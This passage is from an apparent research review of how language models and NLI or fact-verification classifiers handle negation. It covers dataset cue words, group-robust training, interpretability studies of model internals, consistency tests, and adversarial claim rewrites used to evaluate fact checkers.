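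Their balanced test is more convincing. They copied each example, negated the claim and switched the correct answer to the other warrant. For example, when the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant becomes "all other search engines redirect to Google". Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't choose the correct one from its wording alone. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50.4% on this test, and its best run reached 53.3%.

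A model that chose the same warrant regardless of the claim would score exactly 50%. The result is therefore consistent with BERT relying on cues in the warrants and making almost no use of the negation in the claim. It doesn't show whether BERT could have interpreted that negation if training had required it.

"Not" was the strongest single cue, but it explains little of the test score. In the test portion, when only one warrant contained "not", that warrant was correct 52% of the time, so always choosing it would gain only about 1.5 points over guessing. BERT's best warrant-only run was 21 points above chance, so it must have used many other words and combinations of them. Niven and Kao also found signs that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

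### What the shortcut costs in training

MultiNLI shows why a model might learn to treat negation as contradiction. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divided the dataset's examples into six groups by label and by whether they contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples were entailments with one of these words.

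Ordinary training minimises the average error. If group g has n_g of the n examples and an average loss of L_g, the quantity to minimise is

L = Σ (n_g / n) · L_g.

Entailments with a negation word make up only 0.74% of the training examples (n_g / n = 0.0074). A model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still have 99.3% training accuracy. About a third of the examples are contradictions, and 7.6% of those, or roughly 5,200, contain "no". Treating "no" as a sign of contradiction therefore helps with far more examples than it harms. A test set drawn from the same source has the same proportions, so the rule improves accuracy there too.

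Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on these data both with standard training and with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the group where it is currently highest.

| Training | Worst group, training data (%) | Worst group, test (%) | All test examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until the model fits the data | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |
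| Group DRO, stopped early | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

The first row does not fully fit the simple explanation that models tolerate errors on rare groups because those errors add little to the training loss. When training ran to the end, BERT made almost no training errors on any group, including the rare ones. It had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning anything from them that worked on new sentences. With early stopping, BERT did poorly on the rare groups in the training data as well.

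Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 12 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points, so BERT can learn to handle these examples better from the same data. Sampling each group equally often did not help. In a separate comparison, it gave 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, against 66.4% for ordinary training. Rebalancing the data may therefore have limited benefit on FEVER too, where Schuster and colleagues got a modest gain from reweighting.

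Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) report in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that the group with the lowest accuracy is usually neutral examples with a negation word, at about 65%, and that the next lowest scores 77%. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, must therefore score at least 77% in that experiment, possibly because many of these examples repeat a negation from the premise, which makes them easy to recognise. The list of negation words omits "not", so the groups "without negation" contain many negated sentences. The gap between groups is therefore only a rough measure of how negation affects the model.

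Jones and colleagues also let the model decline to answer when its confidence was low. When it answered only the half of all examples on which it was most confident, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% on the worst group, neutral examples with negation. The model was therefore confident in many of its errors on that group, as one would expect if it had learned a rule and was not merely uncertain.

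### The case against every one-word clue

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word in a proper test of language understanding should carry information about the label, because a competent speaker judges a sentence by combining its words. In a test with three labels, each word should therefore appear with each label a third of the time. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and treat any departure from it as an artefact of data collection.

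They model the departure as a kind of rejection. In the version with two labels, an annotator draws examples from an unbiased source, but throws out those that combine a certain word with the "wrong" label with probability r. All the examples with the favoured label survive, and a share 1 − r of the others. The favoured label's share among examples with the word becomes

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

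The share is a half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not move the share back towards a half.

To decide whether a word is an artefact, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. Take "Nobody" in SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted 592 occurrences in about a third of the training data, 93% of them in contradictions. With p₀ = 1/3:

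- the standard error is √(0.2222 / 592) ≈ 0.0194;
- z is (0.93 − 0.333) / 0.0194 ≈ 30.8.

The threshold is about 5 because Gardner and colleagues test 28,000 words at once and set a strict limit on false alarms. "Nobody" is well above it. With three labels, the rejection model gives a share of 1 / (3 − 2r), where r is the rejection rate. A share of 0.93 therefore implies that annotators behaved as if they had rejected 96% of the entailed and neutral sentences with "Nobody".

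The test differs from LMI and similar rankings in how it treats common words. A word with 592 occurrences counts as an artefact once 43% of them share a label, while a word with 10,000 needs only 36%. A word that occurs five times can't reach the threshold even if all five share a label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for neutral hypotheses, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These resemble the function words that Schulte and colleagues found hard to explain in FEVER.

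Gardner and colleagues also tested whether a model uses these weak clues. They gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are so unnatural that the effect in whole sentences could be quite different.

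Their account also suggests why networks tend to learn such rules. In an ordinary dataset, hardly any two examples differ by one word and have different labels. A function whose output rarely changes when one word changes will therefore fit the data about as well as the correct function, which may have to change its answer often. A learner that tends towards simpler functions will learn the less sensitive one. Paired examples, such as those in the symmetric set and VitaminC, add the missing cases where similar inputs have different labels.

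But edited examples can introduce their own bias. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions about independence, that practical editing removes one-word clues only if the edits change the label about half the time. In a set of yes/no questions, edits to the median word changed the answer 43% of the time, and most of the clues disappeared. In a set of film reviews, the edits always reversed the label, and the clues remained. Thorne's negation rules for FEVER also reverse the verdict every time, so their output would be risky training data unless mixed with edits that preserve the verdict.

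### Needed, but not enough

This argument treats "not" and "cat" alike. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) object that the two differ because a model may need "not" to decide the label. In one example, the premise says a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". With "not" covered, nobody can tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise, so a model that ignored the word would be worse at the task.

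Two probabilities describe a word's relation to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the word and the label would lose the label if the word were replaced with another. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example without the label would produce the label. A film director's name in a review scores low on both. Negation scores high on necessity but is not sufficient.

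Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by having a language model replace the word in question in 20 random examples, then relabelling the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation and zero for punctuation. With so few examples, the true figure for negation could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.95.

Adding a plain denial turns entailment into contradiction but leaves neutral unchanged. If entailment and neutral are equally common, the probability of sufficiency, or the chance that adding "not" produces a contradiction, is one half. "Not" is therefore a strong clue only when combined with the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

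*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) treats the same dispute as one over whether a spurious clue is a word that predicts the label by itself or one that predicts the label without causing it. The symmetric FEVER set shows that a word can affect the label without predicting it by itself. In a complete set of four, "did not" predicts nothing, yet removing it from a claim reverses the correct verdict. The condition that Gardner and colleagues propose makes sense as a requirement for test data, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that a model's output should not depend on "not".

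This matters in practice for anyone trying to remove the cue. One method erases a feature from a network's internal representation of a sentence. When Joshi and colleagues used it to erase negation, accuracy on the main task held up for a while and then fell suddenly. Erasing an irrelevant punctuation mark did not cause such a drop.

Methods that balance the training data do not remove information about negation from the model. A simple probe could still detect negation in RoBERTa's representations with 88% to 90% accuracy after training with any of four such methods, compared with 87% for the ordinary model. A model has to represent "not" to combine it with other words, so this result does not mean the methods failed.

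Deleting the examples that create the shortcut does not work well either. Gururangan and colleagues note that discarding every contradiction with "no" turns the word into a clue to the other two labels. Similarly, if the refuted claims with "did not" were removed from FEVER, about 65% of the remaining training claims with that phrase would be supported, and it would become a cue for SUPPORTS. The better remedy is to add negated claims with the other verdicts.

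Testing is also harder, because a model that changes its verdict when "not" is deleted may be working correctly. A fair test has to keep the "not" and change something else, but the model may then fail because of the new material, as with the symmetric set's invented evidence. Joshi and colleagues show how much new material can matter in tests of word overlap, another necessary clue. On non-entailed sentence pairs that share most of their words, RoBERTa scored 93.6% when the pairs came from MultiNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set with more difficult grammar.

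### When language models write the data

Crowd workers took shortcuts because they were in a hurry, so a language model might do better. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They trained BERT on the hypotheses alone and also checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source.

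| Writer of the hypotheses | BERT trained on the same source (%) | BERT trained on SNLI (%) | Labels judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72 | 72 | 92.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 91 | 70 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 65 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 88 | 94.3 |

Hypotheses written by all three models contained stronger clues to their labels than human-written ones did. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but its hypotheses were also the easiest to classify without the premise. A collection can be badly skewed even when each sentence in it is fine. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's than on new human ones, which suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contain some of the same cues more consistently.

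Only some of the give-away words were negations. In Mistral's data, "not" occurred 8,068 times, 94% of them in contradictions, so up to 17% of Mistral's contradictions may have contained it. But none of "not", "no", "never" and "nobody" is among the ten leading contradiction words for GPT-4 or Llama. GPT-4's leading contradiction word was "swimming", which occurred 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions. Up to a third of GPT-4's contradictions may therefore have mentioned swimming, often "in a pool". Some other give-aways, such as Llama's "Someone" and "catch", came from the example in the prompt.

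Proebsting and Poliak's experiment shows that a dataset can contain cue words even when its labels are correct. They deliberately studied unfiltered output, and the models they used date from 2023. Newer models may vary their sentences more, and a careful dataset builder would filter the results.

Hypothesis-only scores are much lower on some recent datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two versions of Google's Gemma without the premise, and 77% to 88% with it. The paper takes the low scores as a sign that the data are free of simple artefacts, since guessing would give 33.3%. That conclusion may be premature, because if the models had not trained on the dataset, they could not have learned its writers' habits. A model that sensibly answered "neutral" whenever it had no premise would get a macro F1 of only about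 17% on balanced data, whatever cues the hypotheses contained. A classifier trained on the hypotheses alone, like those of Poliak and colleagues, would be a better check.

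## How newer language models handle negation, in general and when checking claims

A large language model not trained on FEVER is unlikely to have learned from that dataset to associate "did not" with the REFUTES label. If the model still makes errors on negated text, there are three likely explanations: it processes negation badly, it learned to rely on cue words from other data, or the test is flawed.

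Findings about how language models handle negation go out of date quickly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recounts that Truong and colleagues tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks in 2023. They found that larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less, unless the models had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. In at least one newer family of models, size seems to help, but errors remain common.

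### Questions with and without "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues ran the most recent large test in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026). They built 105,048 pairs of prompts that differ only by a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a good answer to the second question. They kept only the pairs whose first question the model had answered correctly, then measured how often its answer changed under negation.

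The table gives these rates for three of the six question sources and for all six combined. PopQA questions are about real facts. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds questions are about invented people and places, so the model has to find the answers in the supplied documents.

| Model | PopQA (%) | PhantomWiki (%) | SynthWorlds (%) | All sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.3 | 26.8 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
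| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 56.2 | 65.3 | 30.5 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 40.8 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 58.1 | 50.4 | 42.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3-27B-IT | 68.2 | 70.1 | 42.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 34.9 | 60.3 |

(The last column covers only the four text sources for Llama and OLMo, and also two sets of questions about images for the rest.)

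Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. When the models changed their answer, the new one was usually of the right kind, such as another city. Within the Gemma family, larger models did better. Neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna was the strongest model of late 2026, so these rates don't show how well the best systems handle negation.

These tests differ from claim checking because none requires a verdict. Five of the six sources consist of questions, and the sixth, RippleEdits, consists of unfinished sentences. A model has to find an alternative to Madrid, whereas a verifier given a negated claim only has to choose among verdicts. In both tasks, however, "not" has to affect the output. A verifier that repeated its verdict after a claim was correctly negated would be making a similar error, and the results on invented worlds show that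 this kind of error can happen even when the relevant facts are in the prompt.

Yoon and colleagues also found that a model tends to favour one answer within each category when a question is negated, which they call "negation bias". If "Paris" is the favoured city, the model will do well when asked what is not the capital of Spain and badly when asked what is not the capital of France. Gemma 3-12B-IT changed its answer when the question was negated in 53.2% of cases where the original answer was not the favoured one, but in 34.2% where it was. The word "not" seems to act as a cue for a stock answer, much as it could cue a FEVER-trained verifier to predict REFUTES.

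Some of the repetition may come from the oddness of the questions. Someone who reads "What is not the capital of Spain?" might take the "not" for a mistake and answer "Madrid". GPT-5.6 Luna screened the questions for grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation before the models were tested, and rejected 17% of them. Most of the scope failures involved "never", which adds a reference to time, as in "What is never the capital of India?" The screening removed badly formed questions, but well-formed questions can still be unnatural.

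GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, including its own. In a check of 240 examples answered by Gemma 3-12B-IT, its grades matched the majority grade from human annotators 96% of the time, so grading errors probably explain little of the results.

### Judging negated statements against a source

Hallucination detection, in which a model judges whether a text departs from its source or from known facts, is much closer to fact verification. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) took texts labelled faithful or hallucinated and had GPT-4o add one "not" to each to reverse its label. GPT-4o then checked the results in three further runs. Only 1,950 of 6,257 texts passed all the checks, and the researchers then read all 1,950.

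Accuracy fell for all four models tested on the largest group, 1,200 examples from the HaluEval dataset. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on the negated texts by correct label, calculated from the published counts assuming 600 texts per label.

| Model | Before negation (%) | After negation (%) | After negation, correct label "hallucinated" (%) | After negation, correct label "faithful" (%) |
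|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.4 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6 | 50.7 | 70.3 | 31.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 63.0 | 51.4 | 96.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.3 | 42.0 | 77.8 | 6.2 |

These results are broken down by original verdict, unlike those of the rule-based FEVER attacks. Negation reversed each text's label, so texts labelled "hallucinated" had been faithful before the edit, and vice versa. Mistral was right on nearly all the negated texts labelled "hallucinated" and almost none of those labelled "faithful". A verifier that treats "not" as a sign of REFUTES would be expected to make the same errors, yet Mistral had not been trained on FEVER for this task.

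Mistral did not simply call everything hallucinated. On the unnegated texts, its correct answers included 413 hallucinated and 427 faithful ones. (Those counts imply a somewhat higher accuracy than the 63.0% in the table, so they may come from a different run, but they are far from lopsided.)

The cue-word explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well. A model that labelled every negated text "hallucinated" would score 50%, but Qwen3-4B scored 42%, so some of its errors must have another cause, such as repeating its verdict from before the negation or failing to answer in the required format.

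The test may account for part of the pattern. Suppose the question is who directed *Bullitt* and the hallucinated answer is that Phillip D'Antoni did. Adding "not" changes the answer to "Phillip D'Antoni did not direct it", which is true but doesn't answer the question. A model might reasonably reject it as a bad answer. This affects only texts that were hallucinated before the edit, which are the ones the models did worst on. Negated claims in a fact verification test would avoid the problem, because a claim doesn't have to answer a question.

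More guidance in the prompt did not solve the problem. With four worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, accuracy on the negated HaluEval texts was between 46% and 54% for all four models. But the largest of these models has only 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

Seo and colleagues also tracked how the probability of a model's first output word changed from layer to layer. They found only small differences between the original and negated texts and concluded that the models barely recognise what a negation changes. This measure could miss a shift towards the right verdict that falls short of it.

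### What happens inside a model

To find such changes, researchers have to look at both which answer a model outputs and how strongly it prefers each one. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, did this with 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". Each pair has two candidate answers, one correct for each sentence.

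A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Let d be the score of the answer that is correct under negation minus the score of the other answer. Then:

- accuracy on negated sentences is the share of pairs for which d(negated) > 0;
- sensitivity is the share of pairs for which d(negated) > d(original).

Suppose the candidates are "dog" and "bird". If "dog" scores 4 and "bird" 9 after "can fly", d is −5. If they score 5.5 and 7 after "cannot fly", d is −1.5. The model still scores "bird" higher, so its answer is wrong, but the negation has moved d in the right direction, and the pair counts towards sensitivity.

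| Model | Accuracy without negation (%) | Accuracy with negation (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy with negation, later attention blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

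All six models did poorly on the negated sentences, but "not" or "cannot" almost always moved their scores in the right direction. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the negation.

The last column comes from an experiment on attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another. Zhou and colleagues blocked the heads in a chosen layer and every later one, so that each position could draw only on itself and the start of the text. Accuracy rose by 8 to 21 points, whereas it should have fallen if the later heads were needed to interpret the negation.

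They conclude that these heads contain a shortcut that promotes words that often occur with the negated word. For example, "fly" promotes "bird" whether or not "cannot" comes before it. In OLMo-2, whose developers released versions from different stages of training, accuracy on negated sentences fell and then partly recovered during pretraining. The shortcut therefore seems to come from general text rather than a fact-checking dataset.

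The gains in the table are probably a little too large, because each is based on the highest accuracy over all possible starting layers. Even so, about a third of the answers stayed wrong, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

The same study traced how the negation is processed before the shortcut takes effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the main steps are:

1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell from that position alone, almost perfectly, whether the word is negated.
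2. Around layer 14, attention heads carry a combined meaning to the end of the sentence, where the model chooses the next word. After "not gas", for instance, their output promotes "solid". Blocking these heads sharply lowers accuracy on negated sentences.
3. The same heads also weaken words related to the negated concept, though less often.
4. Later feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each position, turn the combined meaning into specific answers. After "not gas", one such component promotes "metal" and "silver".

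The model copies the negation and computes a meaning for the negated phrase, but other attention heads, around layer 17, often override the result. Blocking those heads improves accuracy.

The evidence for the second and third steps comes partly from another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers used to classify whether the promoted words were related to the negated phrase. By its classifications, more than 80% of the examples had at least one related word, and more than 30% had a weakened word related to the original concept. Some matches could be accidental, since each example had ten words from each of nine layers. But matches were most common at layer 14, where blocking attention did the most damage, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. The fourth step has less support, because only 8 of the roughly 20 examples the researchers inspected by hand contained components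 they could interpret.

Yoon and colleagues give a somewhat different account, based mainly on Gemma 3-12B-IT. They found that some attention heads retrieve the original answer, and that these heads draw less on the relevant words when the prompt contains a negation. Other heads promote the general category, such as cities, and feed-forward components promote favoured members of that category. No part of this process reliably uses the original answer to determine which alternative to exclude.

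In their account, errors occur because the correction is too weak. In one head, attention to the words that lead to the original answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. Doubling the effect of negation on selected feed-forward components changed about 41% of the repeated answers. Models were also more likely to repeat an answer they had been confident in, as expected if the correction must overcome a strong preference.

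The two accounts agree that models process "not" and that competing preferences often override it. They differ on how the alternative arises, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model can compute an alternative for "not gas" because gas has a natural opposite, whereas "not the capital of Spain" fits every city except Madrid and gives no reason to choose Paris.

Yoon and colleagues then tested a remedy that strengthens the model's own correction. Let s(original) be the scores after the ordinary question and s(negated) those after the negated one. The training target is

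s(target) = s(original) + β · [s(negated) − s(original)],

where β is at least 1 and just large enough to put an alternative ahead by a set margin. The margin is a fixed fraction of the original lead, so more confident answers need a larger correction. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the ordinary question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. With β = 2, the target scores are 6 for "Madrid" and 8 for "Paris", which gives "Paris" a lead equal to half of Madrid's original one.

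After training on PopQA, Gemma 3-12B-IT changed its answer in 96.6% of the PopQA cases, up from 58.1%, and in 85.0% of the cases from the other five sources, up from 46.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gave similar rates, but it replaced one shortcut with another, which the overall score did not show. The model came to rely on a handful of stock replies, and when the stock reply was the answer it had to avoid, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

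Neither study examined a model while it judged a claim against evidence. Their results make it plausible that a verifier could process a negation correctly but still give the wrong verdict because the claim and the evidence share many words, as Thorne and Vlachos suspected of the 2018 FEVER systems. Testing this would require tracing the scores for SUPPORTS and REFUTES in the same way.

### Negation without a simple "not"

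Both studies of model internals focused on clear, explicit negation. Zhou and colleagues left out words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". Yoon and colleagues discarded questions in which the negation applied to only part of the original proposition.

Linguists call negation within part of a clause sub-clausal, and the inference test suite NaN-NLI focuses on it. A typical example, "Not all of the albums reached the top ten", contradicts "All of the albums reached the top ten" but leaves open whether any did. A model that treated "not" as denying the whole sentence's content might wrongly conclude that no album reached the top ten. The mechanism found for "not gas" may not help, because "all" has no obvious opposite for a model to promote.

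Seo and colleagues tried to measure the effect of other forms of negation by replacing some uses of "not" in the HaluEval texts. They changed 5% of the examples to implicit negation, such as "fails to" or "hardly", and another 5% to negative prefixes and suffixes, such as "incorrect" or "useless". They concluded that a mixture of forms exposes weaknesses specific to each model.

The scores don't support much of a conclusion. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the 400 question-answering examples fell by exactly ten points, or 40 examples. Only about 40 examples had changed, so to explain the drop, the model would have had to get all of them right before the change and all of them wrong afterwards. Something else probably differed between the runs. Qwen3-4B's three scores were identical in both runs.

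*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compares prefixes with "not", but a prefix often produces a contrary rather than a plain denial. For example, "unhappy" means more than "not happy". If a test treats the two forms as equivalent, a model that answers them differently may sometimes be right.

### Does the verdict on a claim match the verdict on its denial?

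A claim and its denial can also test a model without any labels, because if the model outputs "true" for both, one answer must be wrong. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of consistency in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. In one of their examples, reprinted in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

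The example is weaker than it looks because, in English, "yes" in reply to a negative question often means that the positive statement is true, as in "Isn't it cold today?" "Yes, it is." Llama 2's two answers may therefore have the same meaning. Asking it to judge the statement "An albatross is not an organism" would remove the ambiguity. In most of their tests, Ghosh and colleagues negated a fact by replacing one of its entities rather than by adding "not". This usually gives a contrary, so the results reflect how consistently a model recalls facts more than how it processes "not".

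In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of premises and asked whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then asked the same question about the hypothesis's logical negation. As with FEVER's verdicts, negation swaps the correct answers "true" and "false" and leaves "unknown" unchanged. The premises and hypotheses were formulas in formal logic, so the scope of the negation was unambiguous.

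On 204 examples, GPT-5.2 was 63.7% accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 42.2% accurate when asked only about the original hypothesis. Their main error was answering "unknown" when the premises did settle the hypothesis, which GPT-5.2 did in 41.5% of such cases and Claude in 72.6%. The researchers did not let either model reason step by step, and they warn that the scores don't represent what the models can do.

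Consistency is a useful measure only alongside accuracy, because a model that answers "unknown" to both a hypothesis and its denial is consistent even if the premises prove one of them. For a fact-checking model, the equivalent would be to output NOT ENOUGH INFO for both "Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates" and its denial.

Huang and colleagues used the link between the two questions to correct errors. When one answer was "unknown" and the other definite, their program asked the model to reconsider. If only one answer was still "unknown" after that, the program inferred it from the definite one. When both stayed "unknown", it asked simpler yes-or-no questions about each side. Accuracy rose to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the method required four to five model calls per example. Claude also gave more definite answers where "unknown" was correct, and these errors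 rose from 13 to 21.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) compared how often models endorsed an action in a moral dilemma when asked whether someone should do it and when asked whether they should not. Rejecting "They should not rob the store" counted as endorsing the robbery. For small open-weight models, endorsement rose from 24% with the positive wording to 77% with the negative one.

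That is almost exactly what you would expect if "not" had no effect. A model that accepted 24% of the positive statements would also accept 24% of the negative ones and reject the other 76%, and those rejections count as endorsements. A related audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), found a similar rise, from 29% to 80%, and attributes it to models that attend to the robbery and ignore the "not". But a model that rejected about three quarters of all statements out of caution would produce the same totals. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to check whether the model accepted the same scenarios under both wordings.

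Commercial models' answers changed much less with the wording. Those of Chinese origin gave their endorsement 37% of the time with the positive wording and 21% with the negative one. These audits concern advice rather than facts, and a model may have been trained not to approve of almost anything in a dilemma. Still, the gap between groups of models is a reason not to generalise from small open models to all language models.

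### Negated claims in tests of fact checkers

In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) tested language models as verifiers and reported the results by type of edit. They had GPT-4o turn claims into diagrams of their meaning, change one element and write out the new claims, which they then corrected by hand. The final test has 200 claims, all derived from 20 claims in the second FEVER competition, and allows only two verdicts.

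The table shows the accuracy of models that had no extra training for the task. The first row is for comparison and covers an edit that adds a background topic without changing the verdict.

| Edit | Claims | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic added, same verdict | 20 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Negation added | 17 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
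| Negation removed | 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Word such as "hardly" or "barely" added | 20 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Expression of doubt, reversed verdict | 20 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4o did clearly worse when the edit reversed the verdict, but the samples are tiny. Its 64.7% on added negations means 11 correct answers out of 17, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 41% to 83%. Only three claims had a negation removed, too few to conclude much. The paper doesn't separate the results by original verdict, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4o treated "not" as a sign of refutation or failed to change its verdict in response to it. All four models predate 2026.

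Some of the labels for the other edits are doubtful. One edit turns a claim about a screenwriter's date of birth into a claim that the general public doubts that date. Dhole and colleagues treat this as a reversal, but evidence about a birth doesn't show what the public believes. Under FEVER's guidelines, the verdict would be NOT ENOUGH INFO, which the models could not choose. At least part of the low score on expressions of doubt is therefore due to the test itself.

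Labels were an even bigger problem in the larger test sets that the researchers created without manual correction. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the automatic label on 23 of 24 edits meant to preserve the verdict, but on only 13 of 33 meant to reverse it. GPT-4o's accuracy of 28.6% on one kind of negation in those sets is poor evidence that it can't handle negation, because it may often have been right when the label was wrong.

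Training on edited claims seemed to help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on added negations rose from 64.7% to 82.4% after training on ordinary claims from the competition, and to 94.1% when the training data also included edited claims. On claims with words like "hardly", ordinary training lowered accuracy from 70% to 55%, while training that included edited claims raised it to 80%. Each of these gains amounts to a few claims. GPT-4o also produced both the training edits and the first drafts of the test claims, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with GPT-4o's style.

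The systems in these tests were given their evidence, but many newer fact checkers have a language model search the web for it. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these newer systems in February 2026. An automated program rewrote each claim repeatedly, using feedback from a substitute fact checker, until the verdict changed or the program had made ten attempts. The rewrites were supposed to keep the original meaning. They included less common wording, irrelevant but true details, longer chains of reasoning and double negation.

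| System | Original claims (%) | Rewritten claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-search-preview (the substitute) | 90.5 | 57.4 |
| HiSS | 77.5 | 61.9 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 51.1 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 53.7 |

These drops can't be attributed to double negation specifically, because it was one of ten kinds of rewrite and Ou and colleagues did not score the kinds separately. A correct double negation should leave the verdict unchanged, so a verifier that ignored both negative words would get the right answer by accident. One that treated any negative word as a sign of falsehood would label both true and false claims as false, so it would get only the false ones right.

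The search could also have caused much of the loss. Ou and colleagues note that GPT-4o-search-preview often found published fact-checks containing the original claim and its verdict, which helps explain its 90.5% score. A reworded claim may no longer lead to the same article, leaving the model to judge the evidence itself. To measure the effect of double negation, a study would have to provide the same evidence for both versions of each claim and also test a rewrite of similar length without negative words.
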